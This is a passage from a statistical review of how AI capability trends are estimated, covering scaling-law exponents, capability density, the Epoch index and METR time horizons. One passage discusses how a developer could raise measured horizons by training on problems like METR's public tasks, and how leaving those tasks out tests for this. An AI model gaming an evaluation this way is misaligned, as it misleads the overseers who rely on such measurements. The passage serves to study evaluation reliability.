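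Czech and colleagues used the Chinchilla exponents with grids from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum and got an intercept of −0.578 for training tokens instead of −0.555, an error of 4.1 percent. The intercept is a base-10 logarithm, so the recommended number of tokens was 5.1 percent too low at every budget. With grids from half to twice the optimum, it was 0.3 percent too low.

In practice the researcher has to guess where the optimum is. Czech and colleagues simulated two kinds of wrong guess, using five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations. In one, every grid was centred on three times the optimal number of tokens. In the other, the centre drifted from the optimum at the lowest budget to three times the optimum at the highest. For the narrowest grids, their set-up gives the following exponents, with the error in recommended tokens at 10²⁴ operations in brackets.

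| Centre of the grids | α and β equal | α three times β |
|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 0.500 (0%) | 0.750 (−2%) |
| Three times the optimum at every budget | 0.500 (+4%) | 0.750 (+19%) |
| Drifting from the optimum to three times it | 0.504 (+6%) | 0.771 (+35%) |

A constant offset of any size leaves the exponent unchanged, but an offset that drifts changes it, and the resulting error in the recommendation grows with extrapolation beyond the fitted budgets. Wider grids reduce the error from bad centring but increase the error from fitting a parabola.

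Czech and colleagues then examined Meta's Llama 3, using training runs read off a figure in Meta's paper. Their parabola fits reproduced Meta's published exponent of 0.537. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the parabola fits gave a token count about 60 percent higher, and so a model nearly 40 percent smaller, than a direct fit of the full Chinchilla formula to the same runs. Because loss changes slowly near its optimum, even an error this large wastes only 6.5 percent of the budget, or $1.4 million (90 percent interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million).

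Nobody knows the true optimum at that scale, so the estimate relies on the direct fit being right. The best evidence for the direct fit is that the two methods nearly agree once the analyst removes budgets with badly centred grids or hardly any curvature. On the original Chinchilla runs, the same kind of filtering lowered the estimated waste from 37.9 to 12.5 percent of the budget, so the methods still disagreed considerably. Resampling the runs would not have revealed the bias in either case, because every resample keeps the same badly placed grids.

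### Effective size from a reference curve

Researchers often want to express an improvement in loss as an equivalent increase in model size. Leaving out the data term, the Chinchilla formula gives the effective size of a model with loss L as

ln N_eff = [ln A − ln(L − E)]/α

If better training methods lower the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, the gain in ln N_eff is

ln[(2.2 − E)/(2.0 − E)]/α

The answer depends heavily on which version of the Chinchilla law E and α come from. The last row of the table assumes that the improvement took two years.

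| | Original fit | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Gain in ln N_eff | 1.46 | 2.13 |
| Equivalent increase in model size | 4.3 times | 8.4 times |
| Doubling time of effective size | 11.4 months | 7.8 months |

For the same two losses, the refit gives a gain 45 percent larger than the original curve does. A researcher who rated thousands of models with the original curve would get a tight confidence interval around the slower trend and couldn't detect a problem from the scatter of the points.

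Errors in the three parameters affect the trend differently. An error in A adds the same amount to every model's ln N_eff, so it moves only the intercept. An error in α multiplies every ln N_eff by the same factor. An error in E matters most for the best models, because their losses are closest to the floor, so it changes the slope and can also make progress appear to speed up. Under the original fit, a drop in loss from 2.1 to 2.0 adds 28 percent more to ln N_eff than a drop from 2.2 to 2.1, and under the refit it adds 44 percent more.

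The Murphy-Topel approach shows how much of this is ordinary sampling error. Near the refitted values, raising E by its standard error of 0.03 raises the gain by 0.25, and raising α by its standard error of 0.02 lowers it by 0.12. If the two errors were independent, the gain would have a standard error of 0.28. If they have a correlation of 0.9, they partly cancel and the standard error is 0.15. But the formula uses the first-stage covariance matrix V₁, and the original fit's published intervals were far too narrow, so applying the correction to that fit would have added almost nothing to the printed error.

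Leaving out the data term exaggerates the difference between the two fits. If the reference models all trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, each fit adds a data penalty to its floor. The original fit's penalty is larger, which partly offsets its lower E and reduces the gap between the two gains from 45 percent to about 30 percent.

### Capability density

Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use effective size to measure how efficiently developers use parameters. They fit a scaling law that predicts the benchmark performance of a set of reference models from their sizes. A model's effective size is the size at which a reference model would perform equally well, and its capability density is

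effective size / actual size

A density of 2 means that a model performs as well as a reference model twice as large. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) describes a trend fitted through 29 open base models (models without later training as assistants), in which density doubled every 3.3 months.

The logarithm of density is ln N_eff minus the logarithm of the actual size, which is known exactly. If the actual sizes have no trend over time, an error that stretches the reference curve changes the growth rate of density by the same proportion. A miscalibration as large as the 45 percent difference between the two Chinchilla fits would mean a true doubling time of 2.3 or 4.8 months instead of 3.3, depending on its direction. Density would still be growing exponentially either way, so the existence of the trend is much better established than its speed.

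Rating more models would not reduce this uncertainty, because they would all share the same reference curve.

Some errors could also grow with release date. If the newest models outperform all the reference models, their effective sizes come from an extrapolated part of the curve. Near a benchmark's maximum score, one extra correct answer can correspond to a large increase in effective size. Newer models may also have trained on more text that resembles the benchmarks, which would raise their scores, and therefore their densities, without a matching gain in general ability.

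Two checks would address most of this. The first is to calculate the density of reference models that were not used to fit the curve. Their density should be 1 at every size, and if it drifts away from 1 for larger models, the scale is stretched. The second is to repeat the whole analysis with another family of reference models and report how much the doubling time changes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

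The research institute Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, a form of item-response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who took different tests. In its usual form, the expected score of model m on benchmark j is

1/(1 + exp(−k_j(C_m − D_j)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_j the benchmark's difficulty, and k_j determines how sharply scores rise with capability. One joint fit estimates all of these, so models need not have taken the same tests. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, yet the estimated capabilities rise roughly in a straight line over time.

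The scores alone do not determine the units. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every k_j. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale with two anchor models. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. Every other model's index is

130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

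The formula fixes the anchors' scores on this scale, so errors in estimating the anchors affect the scores of all the other models instead. If the fit underestimates the distance between the anchors by 5 percent, every other distance will be 5.3 percent too large, including the index points gained per year. Comparisons within the index are safer. For example, the ratio of this year's growth rate to last year's does not depend on the distance between the anchors.

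*Frontier Lag* examines how far the models in academic evaluations fall behind the best ones available. Its two main trends kept the same directions when it replaced the Epoch index with one from the company Artificial Analysis. But it also uses a threshold of 12 index points to identify papers with badly outdated models, and stretching the scale would change which papers cross it.

Uneven distortion of the scale is more serious than uniform stretching. No model has informative scores on both the easiest and the hardest benchmarks, so the scale connects them through models tested on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. Errors in these connections accumulate. If there are four connections, each with an independent error of 1 point, the distance from one end of the scale to the other is uncertain by 2 points. Models have improved steadily, so position on the scale is closely related to release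 date, and the accumulated error affects the slope.

The same problem complicates Ho and colleagues' plan to use the index to detect sudden accelerations, such as might occur if AI began to automate AI research. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of a new benchmark taken mainly by new models, it will also overestimate those models' capabilities, and the trend will appear to steepen when the benchmark arrives. Leaving out one benchmark at a time and refitting would show whether an acceleration depends on a single test. To estimate the standard error of the trend, the bootstrap should resample both benchmarks and models, then refit the scale, reapply the anchors and recalculate the slope. Adding models can improve this calibration, provided they take tests of different difficulty, whereas it can't improve a fixed reference curve.

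*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) contains the most recent comparison of trends. It matched the Epoch index with its own capability measure, built from a different set of benchmarks, and the two had a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The table gives results for the 93 versions in the paper's main analysis, with each measure in units of its own standard deviation and standard errors in brackets.

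| | Own measure | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the best score per year, March 2024 to October 2026 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Effect of capability on the logarithm of demand | 1.85 (0.48) | 2.05 (0.40) |
| Annual loss of demand for an unchanged model, in log units | 2.27 | 2.34 |

The growth rates differ by 7 percent and the effects on demand by 11 percent, in opposite directions. The last row is essentially their product, and it differs by only 3 percent. Stretching a capability scale raises the growth rate and lowers the effect of each unit in the same proportion, so the product doesn't depend on the units. This is good evidence that the choice of benchmarks does not determine the result, though the comparison would not reveal errors common to both measures.

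The growth rates in the first row are slopes of the running maximum, the highest score so far in each month. A record stays in the data until another model beats it, so the monthly points are not independent and an ordinary standard error would be too small. The maximum of noisy scores is also biased upward, and if developers release more models each year, this bias grows and steepens the trend.

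Even a perfectly calibrated index has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to anything measurable outside them, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. A growth rate in index points is meaningful only relative to the distance between two particular models.

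## AI time horizons regressed on release date

A time horizon is measured in the hours of human work a task takes, whereas an index point has no natural unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series and reports how long the horizon takes to double. METR shares its data, so other researchers have been able to reanalyse both stages of the analysis.

### From test results to a doubling time

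METR gives AIs tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a length, the time that a skilled professional needs to complete it. In the first stage, METR fits a separate success curve for each AI,

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^g)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and g determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and equals h·(1/4)^(1/g).

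*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) describes METR's current version of this calculation. The suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and task lengths range from one second to more than 20 hours. METR measured the length of most tasks by paying professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of the tasks had no valid timings, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. Each AI usually attempts each task six to eight times. The fit weights each task by 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families don't dominate.

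The second stage is an ordinary regression,

log₂ h = a + b × release date

With the date in years, the doubling time is 12/b months. The regression includes only AIs that set a record when they appeared.

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using about 170 tasks. They estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a factor of 3.3 a year, with signs of faster growth in 2024.

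By May 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best AIs, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new suite adds much longer tasks. On the new figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a factor of ten a year.

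### How uncertain one horizon is

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and then recalculates the weights and refits the curve. Drawing families and tasks before attempts matters because attempts at the same task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that AIs passed every attempt or failed every attempt in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if attempts were independent. A bootstrap that drew only attempts would count eight attempts at one task as eight independent pieces of evidence.

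The table converts the intervals to standard errors of log h by dividing their width in natural logarithms by 3.92. The first two rows come from Kwa (2026), *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, and the first uses the typical error given there. The third comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| AI | Horizon | 95% interval | Standard error of log h |
|---|---|---|---|
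| Typical earlier AI | – | Factor of 2 either way | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 0.64 |

The newer AIs have larger errors because few tasks are long enough to show where they start to fail. Their success curves are also very flat. Barry's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes g about 0.59. The fitted chance of success is 60 percent on a six-hour task and 40 percent on a 24-hour one. An error of ten percentage points in the success rate therefore doubles or halves the horizon.

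Errors of that size are easy to make with so few tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. If an AI passes about half of them, and either always passes or always fails a given task, the success rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. shash42 also pointed out that the task topics are public, so a developer could raise its AI's horizon, even by accident, by training on similar problems.

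Barry checked how much the horizons depend on the public tasks. Leaving these tasks out changed most horizons by 5 to 10 percent but lowered Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this type. Barry concluded that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change one model's horizon.

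Horizons are the outcome in the second regression, so independent errors in them would not bias the slope. But the newest AIs have the largest errors, which would justify giving them less weight. If the true values of log h scatter about the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3, an earlier AI should get 2.2 times the weight of Opus 4.5. Ordinary least squares weights them equally, and the newest AIs also have extra leverage on the slope.

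Errors in the estimated time horizons make the doubling time more uncertain when the releases span a shorter period. Suppose 12 AIs are released at even intervals over seven years, the doubling time is seven months, and the errors in the natural log of the time horizon are independent with a standard deviation of 0.35. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time is then 6.5 to 7.6 months. If the 12 releases instead span two years, with a doubling time of four months and a standard deviation of 0.62, the interval is 3.2 to 5.5 months.

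### Errors that the AIs share

The errors in the horizon estimates are correlated because the AIs attempt the same tasks. A set of tasks that happens to suit AIs raises several horizons at once. This makes comparisons between AIs more precise than the separate intervals suggest, though Kwa describes the improvement as small. The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 2.5. If their errors were independent, the 95 percent interval for that factor would run from 0.4 to 14. The interval excludes 1 (no difference) only if the correlation between the two errors is above about 0.73.

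The shared errors in METR's data partly shift the whole trend and partly change its slope. Early AIs' horizons depend mostly on short tasks and recent AIs' horizons on long tasks, so errors are probably most correlated between AIs of similar ability. An oddity in the one-to-four-hour tasks would lift a whole generation of AIs above the trend, which could look like a burst of progress.

Errors in the task lengths are also shared, and METR's bootstrap leaves them out because it treats every length as exact. Some of these errors hardly affect the trend. For example, Kwa notes that using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25 percent. If it raised them all by the same percentage, the doubling time would stay the same.

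Errors that depend on task length can change the estimated doubling time. Suppose the recorded lengths are right for the shortest tasks, but the overestimate grows steadily until the longest tasks are recorded at twice their true length. Kwa puts the range of lengths at roughly a factor of 10,000, so this error would stretch the logarithmic scale by only 8 percent. If the measured doubling time were 7 months, the true one would be 7.6 months.

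The recent trend is much more sensitive to such errors. If measured horizons double every four months, they double three times in a year. If the recorded task lengths near the horizon are correct at the start of that year but twice the true lengths by the end, one of the three doublings comes from the error and the real doubling time is six months. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. A statistician who works with METR says about five of the 30 longest tasks have them.

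*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through both stages, including failed attempts and tasks whose length was only guessed. This widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times show, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

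ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If METR did, they would have finished faster than average, making the recorded lengths of those tasks too short. Time horizons would then have grown faster than measured.

### Success curves that are too flat

For a strong AI, a flatter curve usually means a longer 50 percent horizon. Most of the tasks are shorter than the AI's horizon, so they determine the part of the curve where it usually succeeds, and the fit extrapolates from there to the 50 percent point. Suppose the data fix the 80 percent point at 70 minutes. The curve then reaches 50 percent at about 12 hours if the slope g is 0.59, and at 6.6 hours if g is 0.8. For a weak AI, which fails most tasks, a flatter curve lowers the horizon. Anything that flattens all the curves therefore spreads the horizons apart and makes the trend too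 steep.

Until March 2026, METR's software flattened the fitted curves because it included an unintended penalty on g². Statisticians often add such a penalty to stop a coefficient from becoming too large. Removing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent AIs by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. If an effect of that size had built up over a single year, it would have made a true doubling time of 4.5 months look like 4.0. The bootstrap could not reveal the mistake because every refit included the same penalty.

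Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve, because a steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far below the horizon and so fits even occasional failures there poorly. Barry tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

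Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve, including formulas that allow a small chance of failure on any task and smooth curves with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of about 2. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, so estimating the steepness, g, separately for each AI evidently adds more noise than information.

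### Removing the noise in task lengths with SIMEX

Noise in the task lengths is a third cause of flat curves. Task length is the predictor in the first stage, so the noise attenuates the slope there and causes a systematic error in the time horizons, which are the outcome in the second stage.

Barry estimated the noise in measured times from tasks that several people had completed. The logarithms of their times had a standard deviation of 0.78, so about 80 percent of attempts fell within a factor of three of the true length. Averaging n attempts reduces the variance to 0.78²/n. For tasks with both an expert's guess and a measured time, the logarithmic error of the guesses had a standard deviation of 1.05.

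Nobody can remove this noise from the data, but anyone can add more. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", uses this fact:

1. Choose an amount of extra noise, m, as a multiple of the noise variance already present.
2. Multiply every task length by a random factor whose logarithm has variance m × 0.78²/n for timed tasks, or m × 1.05² for guessed ones. (Barry left the shortest tasks unchanged, because METR had timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.)
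3. Refit the success curve and record the new horizon. Repeat with 200 sets of random factors, then do the same for other values of m.
4. Fit a curve to the results. Barry used new horizon/original horizon = exp(c·m).
5. Read off the value at m = −1.

The total noise variance is 1 + m times the original, so m = −1 corresponds to no noise. For Opus 4.6, the standard curve gave a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36 percent below the original. That makes c about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by 57 percent.

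The table shows Barry's results for Opus 4.6 with four success curves. The uncorrected values follow from the corrected ones and the percentage changes.

| Success curve | Uncorrected horizon | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 5.3 h |
| Logistic with a small chance of failure on any task | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 5.2 h |
| Logistic, same steepness for all AIs | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 5.6 h |
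| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 5.2 h |

The correction brings the curves much closer together, which suggests that noise in the task lengths caused much of their disagreement. The curve whose steepness is shared across AIs barely needs correcting, because one AI's data can't flatten it much.

Even so, the size of the correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150 percent. Overall, Barry estimates that noise-free lengths would lower the horizons of the best AIs by about 30 percent, with anything from 0 to 60 percent possible. The result also depends on the curve in step 4, which can't be checked below m = 0 because there are no data there. If doubling the noise raises the horizon by 57 percent, a straight line through the same two points would put the corrected horizon at 5.2 hours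 instead of 7.6.

A simpler check capped all task lengths at eight hours, because several of the longest seemed likely to be overestimates. This lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks cannot fully explain the long horizons.

### The rate of growth

According to Barry, noise in the task lengths barely affected 50 percent horizons before Opus 4.5. Correcting for this noise therefore lowers the end of the trend and lengthens the doubling time. The table shows how large this effect is when the correction applies to the last two of 12 evenly spaced AIs.

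| Correction to the last two horizons | Doubling time over 7 years | Doubling time over 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 30 percent lower | 7.2 months | 4.3 months |
| 60 percent lower | 7.6 months | 4.8 months |

Time horizons have clearly grown. Kwa says the main result is the same whether GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. Even from 3 seconds to 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the horizon grew more than 6,000-fold. Every correction discussed so far is tiny by comparison. The long-run doubling time of six to seven months is also fairly secure, and Kwa considers this slope much more important than any individual horizon.

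The evidence for a recent acceleration is weaker but has grown during 2026. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in early 2025 gives a horizon of about six hours by November 2026. A horizon of a working week is more than six times that. If the two horizons had independent errors of 0.35 and 0.62, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors. Errors in task length could explain the gap only if they inflated the longest tasks more than sixfold relative to tasks of about an hour. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but the 3.6-month doubling time is much less certain than the long-run figure because it relies on new, very long tasks whose human times are often estimates.

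Both figures also depend on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail more often on longer tasks, so it defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. Under this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period.

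The shapes of the two curves can produce a difference this large. On a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), each curve is a straight line in log t. If an AI's line rises by some amount without changing its steepness g, the 50 percent horizon increases in log t by that amount divided by g, and the crossing point increases by that amount divided by g − g_H, where g_H is the steepness of the human curve. If the human curve is 72 percent as steep as the AI's, the crossing point grows 3.6 times as fast as the horizon, which matches the ratio of the two published doubling times. The crossing point is also 3.6 times as sensitive to errors in the height of either curve. A doubling time of 1.9 months is therefore not evidence that METR measured the 50 percent trend wrongly.

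### The shape of growth

A straight line in the second stage means exponential growth. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted both stages together to see whether the data support that choice. In this model, each AI has an ability, each task has a difficulty that depends on its length and a random term, and the abilities follow a curve over time with some scatter. For the curve, Moss tried a straight line, two shapes that bend upwards and one that levels off.

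All four fitted the current suite's results about equally well, each with a mean squared error of 0.067 in the predicted chances of success, but their forecasts differ greatly. For a horizon of 125 years, one suggested threshold for fully automated coding, an equal mix of the two upward curves gives an average arrival date in 2030 or 2031, depending on the definition of success. The straight line gives a date roughly 1.7 years later, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches that horizon.

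METR replied that it has data going back to 2019, and that a straight line or a slight upward bend would probably fit the whole period best. Moss added the older data, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, although no single smooth curve fitted a visible kink in the trend well. METR says in its FAQ that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This is a good argument against linear growth in hours, which was not one of Moss's four curves, but it doesn't rule out a gentle upward bend or a levelling-off that has yet to begin.

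The replies settled a separate argument about the 80 percent horizon. Moss estimated that AIs find some tasks far harder than others of the same length, with one standard deviation in difficulty matching a 4.7-fold difference in length. Variation that large would make the 80 percent horizon much shorter for a randomly chosen task than for one of typical difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 0.8 minutes for a random task and 21 minutes for a typical one, while METR had published about 15 minutes. Moss took METR's figure to describe typical tasks and concluded that METR overstated the 80 percent horizon about tenfold.

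METR's researchers answered that their curve already comes close to describing a random task because it uses every task of a given length, easy or hard. Moss agreed that calling METR's figure "typical" had been wrong. For recent AIs, a METR statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as the published ones. The statistician suggested that Moss's model gave such low figures because it counted errors in guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Moss says the intervals are also too narrow because the model treats the human times as known.

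METR assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all AIs, that converts human time into difficulty. Their fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

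Their two models predicted results on held-out task families better, on all 12 measures, than a logistic curve with a common steepness. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the flat region hardly affects the current record, but it does affect how to read the trend around the time of GPT-4, when horizons crossed that region.

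Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's logarithmic horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's trend may therefore be better evidence of steady growth in ability on this suite than of an exact exponential in human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They treat the human times as accurate, but noise in those times would flatten their curve too.

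Ability has no natural unit, which also limits claims about the shape of its growth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that test scores can show which AI is better but not by how much. On that view, acceleration on one scale can be steady growth on another. Human time avoids this problem only for claims about human time itself, such as when AIs will complete month-long tasks. Those forecasts depend on how the curve continues beyond the longest task in the suite. Kwa gives an example from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in whose model changing the parameter that sets how quickly the doubling time shrinks moves the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

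### Published horizons as data

Other organisations now use METR's estimates as inputs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes them as benchmark results. At one point it describes the score as the longest task an AI can complete, although its description of the method correctly refers to the 50 percent point of a fitted curve. A researcher who relied on the first description would misread the numbers, because AIs complete many tasks longer than their horizon and fail many shorter ones.

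Errors in the horizons matter more when a study's AIs have similar horizons. Suppose a researcher uses log horizons to predict some economic outcome. If the 12 AIs in the study were released over six years, with horizons doubling every seven months, the log horizons vary so much that standard errors of 0.35 leave a reliability of about 0.98, and attenuation is negligible. If the AIs were released within a few months of each other, the log horizons might have an observed standard deviation of only 0.7. Standard errors of 0.5 would then reduce the reliability to about 0.49, and the estimated slope would be about half the true one. These figures assume independent errors. A full analysis also needs the covariances between the AIs' errors, which the researcher can estimate by resampling METR's tasks for all the AIs at once.

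*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) adds another stage by converting scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons. It then compares these with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In another comparison, the best AI's converted horizon on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate.

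These gaps are too large for first-stage error to explain. The choice of success curve can double an 80 percent horizon, but even a fourfold error would leave the first gap at a factor of eight. The 26.7-hour figure is less reliable because it is well above METR's 16-hour limit for the older suite.

The gap doesn't prove METR's estimates are wrong for METR's own tasks. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, so gaps this large already occur between types of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much of the work inside a company. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but that conclusion depends on the slope of the conversion from index points to hours. If the conversion stretches the top of the scale, the gap will appear to widen even when both horizons grow at the same rate.

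## Small samples and related models

A second-stage regression can mislead even if every exponent in it is exact. Cagnetta and colleagues compared two texts, Pandey five and Barenholtz ten. Studies of public models have more units, but many of those models are closely related.

### Five points and a line

A 95 percent interval extends on either side of the slope by a number of standard errors called the critical t-value, which grows quickly as the degrees of freedom fall. The last column of the table gives the weakest correlation that would be significant at the 5 percent level.

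| Units | Degrees of freedom | Critical t-value | Weakest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.71 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.30 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.18 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 5 | 2.57 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 10 | 2.23 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 30 | 2.04 | 0.35 |

If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of five datasets would find a significant positive correlation only when chance raised the estimate above 0.88. Significant results from very small studies therefore tend to overestimate the true correlation.

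A unit with an unusual value of the predictor has high leverage. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, suggest that twice the average leverage is probably not high and that five times probably is. This rule doesn't help with tiny samples, because leverage cannot exceed 1. For a line fitted to five points it averages 0.4, so no point can reach five times the average. Partial leverage, each unit's share of Σ(x_i − x̄)², is more informative. In Pandey's study, the easiest and hardest datasets together account for 82 percent of it, so the other three have little effect on the slope.

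Leverage is only the potential to change the result. The slope from all the units exceeds the slope without unit i by

(x_i − x̄)·r_i / [(1 − h_i)·Σ(x_j − x̄)²]

where r_i is the unit's residual and h_i its leverage. A distant point that lies exactly on the line changes nothing. Refitting the regression without each unit in turn shows the effect directly, as with the single dataset that supplied half of Pandey's slope for α.

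It is best to report the whole range of these slopes. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) does so when it checks its automated corruption index against a small set of audits coded by people. In one sample, the coefficient ranges from 1.20 to 1.73 and R² from 0.67 to 0.83, depending on which audit the analysis omits. The coefficient keeps the same sign, but its largest value is 44 percent above its smallest, which is a wide spread for estimates the paper calls highly stable.

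Statistical significance can also depend on one unit in the sample. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) tests whether a language model's internal states help predict the formation of attention sinks, tokens that attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention. For one prediction horizon, the pooled estimate stays positive whichever model the analysis omits. For a longer horizon, the confidence interval includes zero only when the analysis omits the model GLM-4. The paper concludes that no single model drives the effect, but the effect's significance at the longer horizon depends on GLM-4.

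The same check works on the first stage. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) refits its scaling laws leaving out one data point at a time and finds that the fits vary more for models that read raw bytes than for those that read tokens.

**Permutation tests** calculate a p-value without using the t distribution. The analyst assigns the exponents to the datasets in every possible order and recalculates the slope each time. The p-value is the share of slopes at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five datasets have 120 possible orders. In Pandey's fits, β falls at every step from the easiest dataset to the hardest, so no other order gives a steeper fall, but two orders give a rise slightly steeper than the observed fall. Counting those two and the observed order, the p-value is 3/120, or 0.025, compared with 0.008 from the t-test. For α it is 4/120, or 0.033, compared with 0.043.

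All four orders that count for α keep the lowest exponent with the hardest dataset and the highest with the easiest. The test therefore does not protect against a result that depends on one or two points. It also cannot provide strong evidence in the smallest studies, since the lowest possible p-value is 1/24 with four datasets and 1/6 with three.

The count is exact only if every order would be equally likely if there were no real relation. This fails if, for example, the hardest datasets have the noisiest exponents. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn against the common belief that such tests are always exact. They also describe Young's (2019) reanalysis of 53 published experiments, in which many significant results were no longer significant under a permutation test, especially where a few observations had high leverage.

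### Families of models

The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters have the same developer and much the same architecture and training data. If that data suits a benchmark, all three will score above the trend.

Suppose that 20 models form five families of four. The true variance of the slope is then

1 + (M − 1)ρ

times the value from the ordinary formula. M is the number of models per family, and ρ is the within-family correlation of the predictor multiplied by that of the residuals. If both correlations are 1, the factor is 4 and the 20 models hold the information of five. If the predictor is the same throughout each family but the residuals have a correlation of only 0.5, the factor is 2.5. The 20 models are then worth eight independent ones, and the true standard error is 58 percent larger than the printed one. For a predictor such as model size, which often varies as much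 within families as between them, the factor may be close to 1.

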